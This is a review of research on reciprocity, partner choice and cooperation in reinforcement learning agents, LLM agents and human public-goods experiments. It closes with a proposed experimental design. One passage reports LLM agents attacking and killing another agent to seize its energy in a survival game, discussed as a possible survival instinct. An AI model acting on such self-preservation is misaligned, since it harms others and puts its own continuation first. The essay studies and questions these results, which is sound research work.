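*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that reciprocity gets harder when agents can't observe one another's helpful acts, because they can't easily tell whether the help will continue. Agents can only repay help they know about, so failing to repay a hidden gift is poor evidence of selfishness.

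### Learning without knowing who your friends are

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained reinforcement learning agents that came to treat cooperative and uncooperative partners differently. His method, RUSP, changes the agents' rewards during training but not the rules of the game.

At the start of each training episode, a program divides the agents into random groups, some with only one member. Each agent's reward is then a weighted average of the payoffs in its group:

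$$\text{reward}_i=\sum_j T_{ij}\,\text{payoff}_j, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij}=1$$

The program draws the weights *T* within a group at random between 0 and 1, including the agent's weight on itself, and scales them to add up to 1. An agent can therefore put more weight on a teammate than on itself. Its weight on anyone outside the group is zero.

Each agent receives its own noisy reading of each of these weights, along with a number indicating how noisy it is. The program draws the noise level separately for each agent and relationship, so Ann may know that she and Dan share rewards while Dan has almost no idea.

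Dan can then learn about their relationship by watching Ann. Baker's prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2. If Ann considers only the current round, she gives when her weight on Dan is above one-third. With two agents, they are in the same group in half the episodes, and her weight is above one-third in three-quarters of those. When they are in different groups, her weight on him is zero, so she has no such reason to give. If she gives, Dan can infer that they are probably in the same group and that his own reward probably includes her payoff, so copying her is sensible when he has poor information.

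For the test, Baker removed the sharing and the noise, so each agent received only its own payoff and knew this was the case. Agents trained only on their own payoffs always defected. Agents trained with RUSP cooperated with each other, and they learned to do so faster when the maximum noise level was higher. Baker then paired the RUSP agents with partners that always defected or always cooperated. The agents defected more against the partner that always defected, so their cooperation depended on how their partner behaved.

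He also changed what the agents knew about their relationship during training:

| Information during training | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| Both agents had the same noisy reading | Mutual defection |
| Equally noisy readings with different errors | Cooperation, often even with a permanent defector |
| Different noise levels and different errors | Cooperation and stronger reciprocity |

This is good evidence for Baker's explanation that agents learn to respond to each other when each may know something the other doesn't. When teammates shared rewards equally and there was no noise, reciprocity never appeared, so sharing rewards was not enough by itself. Training some of the time against older versions of the agents also made reciprocity much more stable.

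The test can't show whether the agents cooperated to return a partner's past cooperation or to encourage more of it, because they never knew which round was the last. In training, each round had a 10% chance of ending the game, and an agent with a responsive partner would have had good reason to keep cooperating.

### Can the agents track a reputation?

Baker next trained groups of three. In each round, two random agents played the prisoner's dilemma while the third watched. In the *hold-out* test, he replaced one agent with a permanent defector or cooperator and kept the tested agent out of play until the final round, when it played against this fixed player. Agents trained with noise usually defected against the defector and cooperated with the cooperator. Selfishly trained agents and agents trained without noise never learned to do this.

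An agent could pass this test without keeping track of individuals. It first observes the fixed player, a permanent cooperator or defector, playing a third agent. The third agent is probably a reciprocator itself, so it will soon match the fixed player, and the observer will see either two cooperators or two defectors. An observer that copied the general level of cooperation would therefore pass. A better test would have the observer watch a permanent cooperator play a permanent defector and then meet one of them. The observer would see the same history in both cases, and only the identity of its partner would differ.

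Baker's *prior rapport* test comes closer to this. The agent under test first played a few rounds with another trained agent, then watched that agent play a permanent defector, and finally met both. It cooperated more with its old partner, by up to 60% in some runs, but only when training had included both noise and many games against older versions of the agents. However, the agent had never played the defector, so a preference for familiar partners could also explain this result.

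### Finding a partner and excluding a rival

In *Prisoner's Buddy*, five agents each choose another agent or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. If Ann chooses Bob and he doesn't choose her, she loses 2 and he gains 1. Agents that sit out and aren't chosen get nothing.

Agents that trained selfishly formed no teams and earned nothing. The payoffs may explain this. Ann gains 1 extra point by choosing Bob if he also chooses her, but loses 2 if he doesn't, so she should choose him only if she thinks the chance that he will choose her is more than two-thirds. When everyone picks at random from four possible partners, that chance is at most a quarter, so agents early in training do best by sitting out.

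RUSP agents split into pairs that usually lasted for most of the episode. Sharing rewards may help pairs form, because an agent with more than two-thirds of its weight on another agent's reward gains by choosing that agent even if it is never chosen back. Baker describes the danger of betrayal once a pair has formed. If Ann and Carol choose each other while Ann's partner Bob still chooses Ann, Ann gets 3 points instead of 2 and Bob drops from 2 to −2. But if Ann switches to Carol and Carol doesn't choose her, Ann drops to −1. Staying together is usually in each partner's own interest, so a long-lasting pair is weak evidence of loyalty.

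*Oasis* is a simulated physical world in which three agents compete for one source of food. Each starts with 20 health and loses 1 per step, and the food restores between 2.1 and 2.7 per step, enough for two agents but not three. An attack takes 5 health from its target. Agents earn 1 point for each step they survive. An agent that dies loses 100 points and is out of play for 100 steps.

When agents were trained selfishly, all three died almost equally often. RUSP agents died less often and earned more, but a single agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Baker concludes that two agents had formed a coalition and mostly kept the third away from the food. The coalition's members cooperated only with each other, and what they gained by keeping the food is enough to explain their attacks.

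The distribution of deaths also doesn't show how the two members treated each other. Baker asks what Ann should do if Bob is injured while helping her drive Carol away and Carol returns with full health. Ann could side with Carol and attack Bob. An experimenter could test Ann's loyalty by deliberately injuring Bob.

Baker acknowledges that RUSP has serious weaknesses. Its agents controlled the food less reliably than agents trained in fixed teams of two against one, even though 1,000 training iterations in Oasis took about 3.8 million episodes. He tested only small numbers of agents. The original experiments used no negative weights, which make an agent value another's losses. When he later added them, agents learned to track reputations much more reliably. In most environments, agents did better in the test when he told them their information was unreliable. This suggests that some of their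 cooperation depended on treating the partner as a possible teammate.

He also tried RUSP in Clean Up and in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. RUSP raised the group's total reward in both games. The noise that made agents reciprocate in pairs made no important difference here, so a researcher who tested only these two group games would have had no reason to include it.

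### Choosing whom to play

Agents can also reward or punish one another through their choice of partner. In Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, each Q-learner saw every other agent's most recent move, chose a partner, and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with it. The chosen agent couldn't refuse. The payoffs were the same as in Leibo and colleagues' version of the game, and each agent learned only from its own payoffs.

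When a program paired the agents at random, they learned to defect. When they could choose, their behaviour changed in stages:

| Approximate episode | What the agents were doing |
|---|---|
| Before 2,500 | Defecting, with little skill at choosing partners |
| 2,500–5,000 | Choosing cooperators and exploiting them |
| 5,000–10,000 | Learning to defect against exploiters |
| After 10,000 | Mostly cooperating with each other |

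By episode 10,000, 90% of the chosen agents had cooperated in their previous game. However, in the second stage agents chose cooperators to exploit them, so we can't treat the choice of a partner as a reward for good behaviour.

Anastassacos and colleagues call the final strategy tit-for-tat, but an agent copied its partner's latest move even if the partner had made it against somebody else. This is indirect reciprocity with the same flaw as image scoring, so an agent that punished a defector was less likely to be chosen next time. At one stage of training, agents that always cooperated therefore earned the most, while others reduced their earnings by punishing defectors.

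The payoffs also meant that being chosen often could not lower an agent's total, since even a cooperator that met a defector earned 0. Subtracting 1 from every payoff would turn this into a donation game, in which a cooperator loses a point each time a defector chooses it. The change would matter because popular agents play more games than others, and cooperation might have more trouble getting started.

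In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) placed 900 learning agents on a grid and let each one choose which of its four neighbours to play. Two neighbours played only if both agreed. Each agent had to make the same move against all its partners, so it could treat neighbours differently only by refusing to play some of them.

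Two cooperators each earned 1, a defector earned *b* against a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0. Nearly all the agents cooperated at *b* = 1.20, but only 29% did at 1.26. In a comparison model where agents imitated successful neighbours, only 54% cooperated even at 1.1. Early in training, two neighbouring cooperators agreed to play 77% of the time, compared with 45% for two defectors. Agents that remembered four rounds kept up their cooperation when *b* rose from 1.20 to 1.22, but cooperation among agents that saw only the latest round fell from 64% to 19%.

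A cooperator in this game earns 0 whether it plays a defector or refuses to play, so refusing deprives the defector of *b* without lowering the cooperator's own payoff. These refusals are therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to punish than a fine that also lowers the punisher's payoff. The training also compared each agent's payoff with the population's average payoff for the opposite move, which an independent learner wouldn't know. But agents that learned only whether to cooperate did worse than those that also learned whom to play, which supports Ren and Zeng's claim that partner choice helped.

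### Trade and theft

The games above had a built-in action for cooperating. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), four agents could only move, pick up food and put it down. Eating fruit and greens together earned 1 point per step, while eating either alone earned 0.1. The two foods grew on opposite sides of the map, and severe penalties for being in the dark brought the agents to a campfire every night.

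For tens of thousands of training iterations, the agents waited by the fire. Then, in four of five trials, they formed two pairs and began to trade. Partners stood one cell apart, each put down half a unit of food, and they swapped places to collect each other's food. Half a unit feeds an agent for five steps, so each partner gained about 4.5 points from a completed trade, while an agent lost only 0.5 points if a cheat took its food.

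Garbus and Pollack tested whether this routine protected the agents from cheating. They took control of one partner and made it either take back its own offer or try to take the other's food without offering any of its own. In every pair, the other agent retrieved its food in time.

They describe the trade as reciprocal altruism, but it needs much less trust than the term suggests. Each agent can withdraw its offer until it sees the other's, so it doesn't have to help first and hope to be repaid later. When one food was plentiful, agents at first gave some away for nothing, but they would never have eaten that food, so giving it away wasn't a sacrifice.

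The pairs were much worse at protecting themselves from outsiders. When the researchers steered a third agent towards a trade, they stole from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs stopped trading after a theft, and some ignored one outsider while guarding against another.

To test whether agents would trade with anybody, Garbus and Pollack kept the usual partners away from the fire and left two agents from different pairs together. Some traded nearly as much as with their usual partners, some traded very little, and many didn't trade at all. The agents may have preferred a trusted partner, since they could recognise each other, or they may never have learned the routine with anyone else. Giving the new pairs more training would help distinguish these explanations, because lack of practice should then matter less.

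In the fifth trial, one agent regularly left some greens on the ground before trading with a second agent. A third agent went to collect them and left the other two alone. When the researchers stopped the first agent from leaving greens behind, the third agent got in the way of the trade and moved to take the food. Garbus and Pollack compare this to *tolerated theft*, in which an animal gives up food that isn't worth defending.

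The agent that left the greens gained an undisturbed trade, so counting them as a gift would overstate its generosity. The third agent may also have interfered only because it needed greens, not to punish the others for not giving it any. The experimenters could check by giving it plenty of greens and seeing whether it still interfered.

### Helping without expecting anything back

An agent can be trained to help without any reciprocity. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, rewarded a helper for giving another agent, the leader, more choice. The helper didn't know the leader's goal, so the method relies on the idea that having more options is useful for almost any goal.

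The simplest measure of choice is the number of different states the leader could reach within *n* steps. A second measure uses entropy, which also takes into account how likely each state is. The cheapest looks only one step ahead and measures how varied the leader's next move is:

$$\text{immediate choice}=-\sum_a \pi_L(a\mid s)\log \pi_L(a\mid s)$$

Here π_L is the probability that the leader takes action *a* in state *s*. The leader's immediate choice is 2 bits if it is equally likely to take any of four moves, and zero if it is certain to take a particular one.

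In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that opened a door. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future learned to hold the door open. In another test, the apple lay at the end of a narrow passage. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance. This increased the leader's measured choice, because the leader would have had fewer options inside the passage, but it also kept the leader from the apple.

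Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested helpers in a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader did about as well with a helper that maximised the leader's immediate choice as with one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers that maximised the leader's immediate choice protected it from pursuers better than helpers that shared its reward. One explanation is that the measure of choice gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the shared reward mostly changed when a pursuer caught the leader.

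These results support using the leader's choice as a rough substitute for its goal when the goal is unknown, but the immediate measure of choice has a weakness. It is based on the variety in the leader's next move, which is low when the leader knows exactly where it is going, even if nothing is in its way. A helper might therefore score better by keeping the leader undecided.

The help is unconditional by design, since the helper's reward doesn't depend on how the leader has treated it. The helpers also gave up almost nothing by helping, because they had little else to gain in these worlds. An experimenter could test how much a helper would sacrifice by letting it collect apples of its own and varying how many it must give up to hold the door.

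### Language models that can give, rob and kill

Some recent experiments let language models choose which agents to help or attack. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) placed them in a simulated hunter-gatherer society where each agent needed health points to survive. An agent could give health to another, rob it to gain health, or fight it, which injured the target but gained the attacker no health. Separating robbing from fighting is useful because profit is a much weaker explanation for a fight, although killing a rival may leave more food for the attacker.

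Each agent's prompt made it selfish, devoted to its family, helpful to those who shared its moral concern, or helpful to everyone. Children inherited their parents' type. Over 20 runs in four settings, agents that helped everyone or those who shared their moral concern survived most consistently, and selfish agents did badly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were following instructions, so the experiment is about which types survive and can't show that language models are reciprocal by nature.

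Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no goal or moral type. In their harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Staying still cost 1 unit per step, and an agent died when it ran out. It could share energy with the other or kill it and take its energy. In half the conditions, the prompt presented the situation as a game:

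| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |

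Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, so each model probably had only six trials per prompt. A model that attacked 30% of the time would have about a 12% chance of never attacking in six trials. The large differences, such as the one between GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Haiku, are more convincing than the small ones.

The paper's abstract reports attack rates of over 80% for the strongest models, but only GPT-4o attacked that often, and GPT-4.1 never did. GPT-4o's rate also fell from 83% to 17% under the "game" prompt, which makes a fixed survival instinct less likely, at least in that model.

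Predation is the obvious explanation for attacks in this test, because an attack could nearly double the attacker's remaining life. Retaliation is also possible, because one agent's stated reasoning mentioned that the other had already attacked it. Masumori and Ikegami could tell these explanations apart by scripting the other agent to attack first or stay peaceful, and by changing whether an attack gained any energy. The sharing figures need a similar check, because two agents that pass energy back and forth both count as sharing even though neither gives anything up overall.

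Other studies use the word "altruism" for behaviour with no particular target. In Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, 225 agents chose which of nine neighbourhoods to live in. Moving to a slightly overcrowded one could benefit the mover while lowering the agents' total satisfaction. Models such as Gemini-2.5-Pro usually prioritised the total, while o1-mini and o3-mini were more selfish unless they could read a shared message board. A move affects all the residents of a neighbourhood alike, so these agents, like contributors to a pool, could not choose a particular neighbour to help.

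### Later support for the early results

More recent work gives good support to Baker's central result for pairs. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, uncertainty about partners also led agents to cooperate, although they never shared rewards. The two training methods are very different, so the result probably doesn't depend on the details of either one.

The evidence that agents can learn to use reputations is less direct. The reinforcement learners in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* acquired strategies based on reputation, but the norms for judging each agent were built into the model. Baker's agents, by contrast, had to remember and judge what they saw. Zhu and colleagues' language models also refused to help a persistent defector, but they had already learned about reputations from human writing.

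The evidence for teams and tolerated theft is weaker. Baker called his Oasis results preliminary, and tolerated theft appeared in only one of the five main trials of the trading game.

Researchers are still working out how best to train and test reciprocal agents. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) uses a model that predicts how the other player will respond to each possible action, and aims for cooperation that others can't easily exploit. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) provides separate test environments for direct reciprocity, gift exchange and image scoring. Testing the same trained agent in all three could show whether it repays its own partners, responds to reputations, or both.

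## What pairs leave out, and experiments that combine both games

Pairwise games make it easier to see whom an agent is helping or attacking, but groups face some problems that never arise between two players. For example, contributions may be worth nothing until enough players have made them. An agent that reciprocates well in pairs may still fail at collective action, which is a good reason to study both kinds of game together.

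### A good that can't be split into pairs

We can break a standard public goods game into donation games because every token adds the same amount to everyone's share. Suppose instead that Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan want a footbridge that costs 60 tokens. Each can contribute 20 tokens or nothing. If at least three contribute, the bridge gets built and is worth 32 tokens to each of the four, including anyone who didn't contribute. If fewer contribute, the tokens are wasted.

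Here is what Ann earns if she contributes and Dan doesn't:

| | Carol keeps her tokens | Carol contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob keeps his tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Bob contributes | 0 | 32 |

Bob's contribution adds nothing to Ann's payoff if Carol keeps her tokens, and 32 if Carol contributes. But in a set of pairwise games, Ann's payoff is the sum of what she earns with Bob, with Carol and with Dan, so Bob's effect on it can't depend on what Carol does. No set of two-player games can therefore reproduce this table, whether they are donation games with different costs and benefits or games of another kind.

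The threshold also changes Ann's incentives:

| Others who contribute | Ann contributes | Ann keeps her tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 32 | 20 |
| 3 | 32 | 52 |

Contributing pays when exactly two others contribute, so in some equilibria three people pay for the bridge, and in another nobody does. If Ann keeps her tokens, she may expect too few others to contribute, or she may expect enough of them to contribute without her. Two people can also face a threshold if a job needs both of them, but then neither can leave it to someone else. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* describes three as the smallest group in which something like a coalition can form.

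Other public goods depend on the lowest contribution. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) uses a weakest-link game in which ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the lowest effort minus their own. If nine choose 10 and one chooses 3, the nine lose 4 points each while the tenth gains 3. One careless player can make everyone else in the group lose points, which can't happen in separate pairs.

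### Small effects and hidden free-riders

In a large group, each member's contribution makes little difference to any other member. Hauser and colleagues doubled all contributions and divided them equally among the members. A contribution of 20 units gave each other member about 1 unit in a group of 39, but only 0.04 units in a group of 1,000.

A pairwise game doesn't have this dilution, because Ann can give Bob 8 tokens no matter how many other partners she has. Pairwise experiments therefore can't show whether agents stop contributing when their contributions no longer make a noticeable difference to anybody. This could matter a lot for reinforcement learners, since Mintz and Fu's agents already had trouble detecting the effects of their own choices in groups of five.

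Group members may also be unable to tell who failed to contribute. Suppose Ann contributes 20 tokens and learns only that the pool holds 60. Dan may have kept all of his tokens, or Bob, Carol and Dan may each have kept about 7. Even if Ann knows that exactly one of the others is a free-rider, a random guess will be wrong two-thirds of the time, and 98 times out of 99 in a group of a hundred.

In a pair, a player who sees that a contribution is missing knows her partner withheld it. In a group, she may not know who did. Making some gifts disappear at random in the pairwise game would not reproduce this uncertainty, because she would be unsure whether her partner gave, rather than which player didn't. An agent that cooperates in pairs because its partner would notice a refusal might free-ride in a group that hides individual contributions.

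### Why pairs of people cooperate so well

People seem to cooperate unusually well in pairs, even when they can't retaliate. In *The Peculiar Power of Pairs* (Sass and Weimann, 2015), people played the same one-shot public goods game four times, a week apart, in groups of two or four. Each person had €10 per session. Each contributed euro returned €0.80 to each member of a pair or €0.40 to each member of a group of four, so the total return was €1.60 either way.

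Nobody learned what the others had done until the final session was over. Participants stated how much they would contribute for each possible contribution by their partner, or each possible average in the group of four. Here are the averages of those answers when people kept the same partners, from *Cooperation of Pairs* (2018), the published version of the study:

| | First session | Fourth session | Change |
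|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | €3.60 | €3.00 | −17% |
| Groups of four | €3.62 | €2.21 | −39% |

The decline in pairs wasn't statistically significant. In another version, where people met new partners every week, groups of four contributed significantly less from the first session, while pairs started at about the same level as before.

When asked which contributions were socially acceptable, people in the published study approved of cooperation to a similar degree in pairs and groups, although Sass and Weimann think that pairs have a stronger norm of cooperation. Matching the other person's behaviour did seem particularly important in pairs.

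Cost could also explain some of the difference. Each euro contributed costs a person a net €0.20 in a pair and €0.60 in a group of four. *Cooperation of Pairs* notes that an experimenter can't change the size of a public goods group without also changing the cost of contributing or the total return. Contributions were almost equal in the first session, which makes this explanation less of a concern, but cheaper contributions might still be easier to keep up.

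Participants in this study got no feedback, so they couldn't respond to what a partner had done, and direct reciprocity can't explain why cooperation held up better in pairs. If learning agents or people cooperate more in a pairwise experiment than in a group, the ability to target individuals may therefore be only part of the reason. A fair test of that ability has to keep the number of partners the same.

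### The same partners, with separate choices

In *Explaining cooperation in groups*, Biele, Rieskamp and Czienskowski (2008) came close to such a test. Some participants played a repeated public goods game, and others played a *social dilemma network*, which split the public good into several two-person goods so that people could cooperate with some members and not others. *A model of reciprocity* (2008), a discussion paper on the same experiment, reports that there were 60 participants, mostly Berlin students, and that those in the network cooperated more.

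The researchers also found that a model of reciprocity predicted people's contributions, and which information they looked up about others, better than two learning models or a measure of how much they generally cared about other people. This supports the idea that people use separate choices to reciprocate. But the 60 participants formed only a modest number of independent groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

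*The Concomitance of Prosociality and Social Networking Agency* (Jia, Romić and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test, in which 735 people on a grid played a repeated donation game. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points to give a neighbour 6. "Constrained" players had to make the same choice towards all their neighbours, while "free" players could choose separately for each. The researchers varied the share of free players from none to all.

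Cooperation rose steadily with the share of free players. Most people defected in most of their interactions when everyone was constrained. When everyone was free, conditional cooperators were the largest group, and they typically played something close to tit-for-tat.

Jia and colleagues found that free players cooperated more from the first round, before they had any behaviour to reciprocate. They conclude that people are more prosocial than earlier experiments suggested. The players may instead have understood the incentives. If Ann can stop helping Dan without also abandoning Bob, she risks less by helping everyone at first, and Dan has more to lose by refusing her. A selfish but far-sighted person could therefore also cooperate more from the first round.

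### A public good beside pairwise games

Hauser and colleagues added a few pairwise games to a large public goods game. In their first experiment, 646 people played 20 rounds in groups averaging 39 members. Each person first decided how much of 20 units to contribute, then played a donation game with each of two fixed neighbours, in which they could pay 6 units to give that neighbour 18.

In the treatment condition, people saw how much their neighbours had contributed before deciding whether to help them. People in the control condition didn't see this, so they could respond only to how a neighbour had treated them. People in the treatment condition contributed 5.7 units more on average. Their contributions held steady, while those in the control condition fell by about a third of a unit per round.

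People used the information mainly to withhold help. Compared with the control condition, they were about 20 percentage points less likely to help a neighbour who had contributed less than they had, but no more likely to help one who had contributed at least as much. Greed doesn't explain this pattern, because a greedy person would refuse high contributors too.

Low contributors gave about 2 units more in the next round after both neighbours had refused to help them, but didn't react measurably when only one had. The payoffs may explain this difference. In a group of 39, contributing all 20 units costs a player about 19, after they get back their own share. Losing one neighbour's help costs 18, slightly less than contributing everything, while losing both costs 36.

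The average penalty was much milder than this. High contributors could expect help roughly 24 percentage points more often than low contributors, which is worth about 9 units per round from two neighbours. That would repay a selfish person for contributing about 9 more units, less than half the endowment. People who contributed more than that probably had other reasons.

The second experiment used a group of 1,000, with only one neighbour per person. People in the control condition now also saw someone's contribution, but it came from a random member rather than the neighbour they could help. Contributions were again higher and more stable in the treatment condition, so seeing another person's contribution wasn't enough by itself. The gap was only 1.5 units, about a quarter of the gap in the first experiment. Hauser and colleagues argue that their method works regardless of group size, but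 they also gave each person one fewer neighbour and changed the control condition, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the larger group.

These results offer a practical way around the limits of a shared pool. The pairwise games let people single out free-riders, as a stage of fines does, but each person needs to deal with only one or two others. This is well worth trying with learning agents, although they would first have to learn that a neighbour's help depends on what they contribute to the pool.

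### The same language models in several games

*The Memory Curse* tested seven language models in both two-player and three-player games. Copies of the same model played together for up to 500 rounds, with a record of between 0 and 80 past rounds in their prompts. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and the trust game, in which one player sends money that grows on the way and the other decides how much to return. Here is how often the models cooperated with 80 rounds of history:

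| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, two players | Trust game, two players | Public goods game, three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 10% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% | 2% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | 35% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Five models always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but their cooperation rates in the public goods game ranged from 4% to 100%. A high cooperation rate in one pairwise game is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will behave in a group. Group size doesn't explain the differences, since five of the seven models cooperated less in the two-player trust game than in the three-player public goods game. The stakes also differed, as mutual cooperation earned twice as much as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma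 but only one and a half times as much in the public goods game.

Across the four games in the study, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell from 75% with two rounds of history to 4% with 80. It cooperated throughout in the prisoner's dilemma, but its history there contained no defections, so this result doesn't show that it would keep cooperating with a long history of them.

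A further test supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 remembered rounds in the trust game with invented records of cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially, so the content of the record mattered more than its length.

The paper calls agents with long memories "grudge-holders". In mixed groups of three, these agents cooperated less than agents with short memories, and adding them lowered the group's total payoff. But because contributions go to a shared pool, lower contributions can't show a grudge against a particular partner. The name also doesn't fit the agents' written reasoning very well. As histories grew, cooperative words became much rarer, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common.

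Training on a group game carried over to pairwise games. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the long-term future from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, fine-tuning raised its cooperation rate from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. The researchers chose the examples for their reasoning rather than their decisions, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Pairing it with a partner that always defects would show whether it had also learned when to stop cooperating.

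Kumar and colleagues asked whether the way models play games predicts how well they work in teams. They ran 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, through six games. They then used each model to staff four small teams, which shared a budget and had to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report. The researchers scored the reports from 0 to 1 on accuracy, quality and completeness.

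After adjusting for ability and the other games, a model that contributed one standard deviation more in the public goods game scored about 0.05 lower on accuracy and 0.27 lower on completeness, but 0.15 higher on quality. Models that chose higher effort in the weakest-link game tended to write reports that were more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. These results don't support choosing a model for a team because it contributes generously in a game.

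The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but each model's behaviour in the games is the same in all of its combinations, so the analysis can compare only 41 models. The published formula has no term for other differences between models, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Two nearly identical resource-sharing games, one with fines and one without, also have large and opposite estimated effects on quality, which often happens when a regression can't separate two closely related measures.

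The strongest result concerns a team production game in which agents withdraw tokens to improve their own work. Models that withdrew more wrote worse reports on all three measures, and Kumar and colleagues interpret low withdrawal as conserving shared resources. However, withdrawing less can be the selfish choice, because their payoff formula subtracts each agent's withdrawal from its own earnings. If all ten agents withdraw 6 tokens, they succeed and earn 14 each, but if one withdraws only 5, everybody fails. All six games were group games, so the study doesn't test whether reciprocity in pairs predicts good teamwork.

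A group of language models can match the overall cooperation of a human group even when its individual agents behave differently from people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large networked prisoner's dilemma experiment with language models in place of people. The model that matched people best, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off. But its agents varied much less than people did, and they responded differently to what their neighbours had done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random improved the match in some respects but did not correct how the agents responded to their neighbours.

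### A crossed design for learning agents

The experiments by Biele and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues varied whether people could treat each partner differently, while Hauser and colleagues varied what people knew about their partners. An experiment with learning agents could vary both at once and hold everything else constant.

Four agents would play with the same stakes as in Ann's game. Each starts a round with 20 tokens and has three switches. Turning on a switch costs 4 tokens and produces 8 for the other agents. In the *tied* version, each switch divides the 8 tokens equally among the three partners, which has the same effect as making a third of a full contribution to the pool. In the *separate* version, each switch gives all 8 tokens to one partner. In both versions, an agent that turns on all three switches pays 12 tokens and gives each partner 8.

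After each round, an agent sees how much it received from each partner. With *identified* partners, these amounts come with fixed names, and in the separate version each switch always belongs to the same partner. With *anonymous* partners, the program shuffles the amounts and the switches every round. Agents in all four conditions therefore have the same number of possible actions and see the same number of amounts. Otherwise, a learner with more options might cooperate less only because it needs more training.

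The game should continue with a probability of 0.9 after each round, which is well above the 0.5 needed for reciprocity to pay. Here is what the main comparisons would show:

| Comparison | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|
| Separate and anonymous, against tied and anonymous | Agents react to receiving gifts unevenly, since neither version lets them choose who benefits |
| Tied and identified, against tied and anonymous | Knowing who gave what affects giving, even when agents can't direct it |
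| Separate and identified, against separate and anonymous | Recognising partners affects giving when agents can direct it |
| Separate and identified, against tied and identified | Directing gifts matters, but any effect in the first row is mixed in |

We would compare the first and last rows to isolate the effect of directing gifts at known partners. Suppose agents with anonymous partners use 30% of their switches when choices are tied and 32% when they are separate, while agents with identified partners use 35% when choices are tied and 70% when they are separate. Separate choices then add 2 percentage points among anonymous partners and 35 among identified ones, so 33 points come from being able to direct gifts at a partner they recognise.

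Agents that train together influence one another, so each training run should count as one observation, however many rounds it contains. An experiment with language models could vary only the sentences in the prompt about where the tokens go and whether partners keep their names.

Higher giving wouldn't show *why* agents give, so the researcher should then freeze each trained agent and test it with probe partners. Suppose Bob and Carol always use all their switches and Dan never uses any. With separate choices and identified partners, four kinds of agent would behave like this:

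| Agent | Tokens spent per round | Gives to Bob and Carol | Gives to Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives | 12 | Always | Always |
| Matches the group's average | 8 | Two-thirds of the time | Two-thirds of the time |
| Repays each partner | 8 | Always | Never |
| Selfish, and knows the probes' strategies | 0 | Never | Never |

The agent that matches the average and the one that repays each partner both spend 8 tokens, so they could make identical contributions to a shared pool. We can distinguish them in the separate version because only the second treats Dan differently.

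The researcher should also swap the probes' roles, in case the agent has learned to favour a particular name or switch. Replacing all three probes with tit-for-tat ones would then distinguish selfish, patient agents from those that have only learned to refuse.

The switches and observations have the same format in every condition, so the researcher can also move a trained agent directly from one condition to another. An agent trained with a pool had no reason to learn which switch belongs to which partner, so it may treat Dan like everybody else when its choices become separate. An agent trained with separate choices may still turn off Dan's switch after moving to the pool, because it hasn't learned that doing so now takes tokens from Bob and Carol. If agents adapt well in one direction and badly in the other, researchers would know which kind of training gives the more general skill.

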